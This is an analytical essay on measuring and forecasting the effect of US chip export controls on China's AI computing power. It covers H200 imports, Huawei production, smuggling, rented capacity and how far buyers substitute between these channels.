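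No comparison group is unaffected by the rules. If a restriction diverts 100,000 chips from China to American developers, the gap between the two countries' chip counts changes by 200,000, twice China's loss. Malaysia and Japan are poor comparisons because Chinese companies rent chips there. Comparing Chinese AI models with others has a further problem, because training compute for the two groups had apparently begun to grow at different rates before the first controls.

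Washington has also tightened the rules on China's chip supply only about five times. If the rules had no effect and purchases were equally likely to rise or fall each time, there would be a 3% chance that purchases fell after all five and a 19% chance that they fell after at least four.

People had anticipated some of the rules. President Trump announced in 2025 that he would allow H200 sales, before the January 2026 rule came out, and the October 2023 limits took effect a month after they were published. The first controls, in October 2022, came with less warning, so their effect is the easiest to isolate, although the ChatGPT boom began soon afterwards.

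Economists often isolate the surprise in a monetary policy announcement by measuring how interest rates move in the minutes around it. Nvidia's share price could serve a similar purpose, but it also responds to many other things. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes one week in November when Nvidia stopped selling H200s in China, the United States issued new export rules, and the company was adjusting to the departure of its chief executive. Nvidia gave no reason for stopping the sales. A researcher who found lower sales afterwards could not attribute them to the new rules alone.

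Researchers also can't treat a US rule as the whole policy, as the H200 shows. AI Central reports that in January, the same month Washington eased its rule, Chinese customs officers received instructions to block the chip, and that by April Nvidia still had no revenue from H200 sales in China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) had described Beijing's power to approve imports selectively as a source of leverage. The early data reflect the combined effect of US permission and Chinese refusal, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if both governments allowed the trade.

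### Forecasting one channel at a time

A forecaster can estimate each source of chips separately and add them up, instead of estimating the total effect of the rules. *Where will China get its compute in 2026?*, published on The Substrate, predicted that China would acquire computing power equal to about 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips during the year, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. About 60% would come from legally imported H200s and 25% from Huawei's Ascend chips made in China. The rest would be smuggled chips and Ascends that foreign factories made illegally through intermediaries.

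The next table converts those shares to H100-equivalents, assuming that a B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, and sets them against other evidence.

| Channel | Forecast for 2026 | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Legal H200 imports | 480,000 | $2.4 billion of sales in one quarter, perhaps 80,000 chips |
| Huawei chips made in China | 200,000 | Epoch AI expects 880,000 from Huawei's total output |
| Smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally abroad | 120,000 | Epoch AI estimates 480,000 smuggled in 2025 |
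| Total | 800,000 | – |

The figure of 80,000 chips assumes a price of $30,000 each. It fits AsiaOne's reports that Washington had approved sales to 10 companies and that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Another 600,000 were still in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Those chips would be worth about $18 billion, so Nvidia had presumably not yet recorded most of them as sales to China.

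Unless Beijing releases the chips in Hong Kong before the end of the year, legal imports will fall far short of the central forecast, although the forecast's interval for this channel included zero and so covered a blockade. When imports depend on a yes-or-no decision like this, the average can be one of the least likely outcomes. For example, a 60% chance of 800,000 imported chips and a 40% chance of none also averages 480,000. A government would learn more from the two scenarios and their probabilities than from the average.

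*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, by the think tank IAPS, examines the high scenario. IAPS estimated that the American cap of half of domestic sales would allow about 890,000 H200s and comparable AMD chips. Buying that many would increase China's processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 baseline. That baseline probably covers only new chips, since the other channels in The Substrate's forecast come to about 320,000, and 890,000 is about 280% of that. It can't include all the compute Chinese companies already use, which ChinaTalk put at 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

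IAPS was apparently right that Nvidia could make enough chips, given how many were waiting in Hong Kong. But the cap was only the most Washington would permit. Actual sales also depended on Chinese customs, and in the best-documented quarter sales were perhaps a tenth of the cap.

Forecasters can update a channel-by-channel forecast for a policy change sooner than they can update a trend line. When Beijing blocked the H200, they could lower the H200 estimate and leave the others alone, whereas a trend line through China's total compute would have changed only after a year or more of new data. The breakdown also shows where forecasters disagree. Epoch AI expects Huawei alone to produce more computing power than The Substrate's central forecast for all channels, probably because the two forecasts make different assumptions about memory supply. If Epoch AI is right, the total for 2026 could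 be close to or above The Substrate's forecast, even though the largest channel mostly failed.

### What happens when one channel closes

Leaving the other estimates alone assumes that buyers who can't get H200s don't buy something else. Let s be the share of the lost compute that buyers replace from other channels. If 400,000 of the expected H200s don't arrive, then:

total = 800,000 − (1 − s) × 400,000

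The total is 400,000 H100-equivalents if buyers replace none of the lost compute, 600,000 if they replace half, and 800,000 if they replace all of it. The blockade could therefore reduce China's compute by anywhere from zero to half, and adding up channels can't narrow that range.

The H20 restriction of 2025 may not give a reliable estimate of s, because much of the smuggling during it might have happened anyway. Before the restriction, Chinese companies were buying H20s equivalent to about 46,000 H100s every three months. During the three months it lasted, buyers reportedly smuggled in the equivalent of about 44,000, which would imply that they replaced nearly all of those purchases. But Epoch AI estimates that smuggling averaged 40,000 H100-equivalents a month over the whole of 2025.

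The speed of substitution also differs between channels. Huawei can't quickly make more chips when memory is scarce, however many customers it gains. Smugglers can respond faster, and foreign data centres could too until November 2026. The Substrate's forecast leaves out rented chips because Chinese companies don't own them. Its author expected one cluster that Oracle was building for ByteDance in Southeast Asia to reach about 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer. That is more than three-quarters of the forecast for all purchases. King calculated that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding more than 60% to China's compute.

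The same assumption affects comparisons between policies. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States would acquire 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if it banned all chip exports and nobody smuggled any. If it instead approved exports of the B30A, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia designed for China, that ratio would fall below 4. The difference between the two policies would be smaller if a ban led to more smuggling.

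An independent estimate of demand, like the one ChinaTalk published alongside its count of supply, could help detect channels missing from the supply count. But that estimate began with a minimum of 558,000 H100-equivalents and reached 2.8 million only by assuming that companies use 20% of their total capacity. At 40%, it would have been 1.4 million. If the supply count missed an entire channel, a reasonable change in the assumed utilisation would hide the omission.
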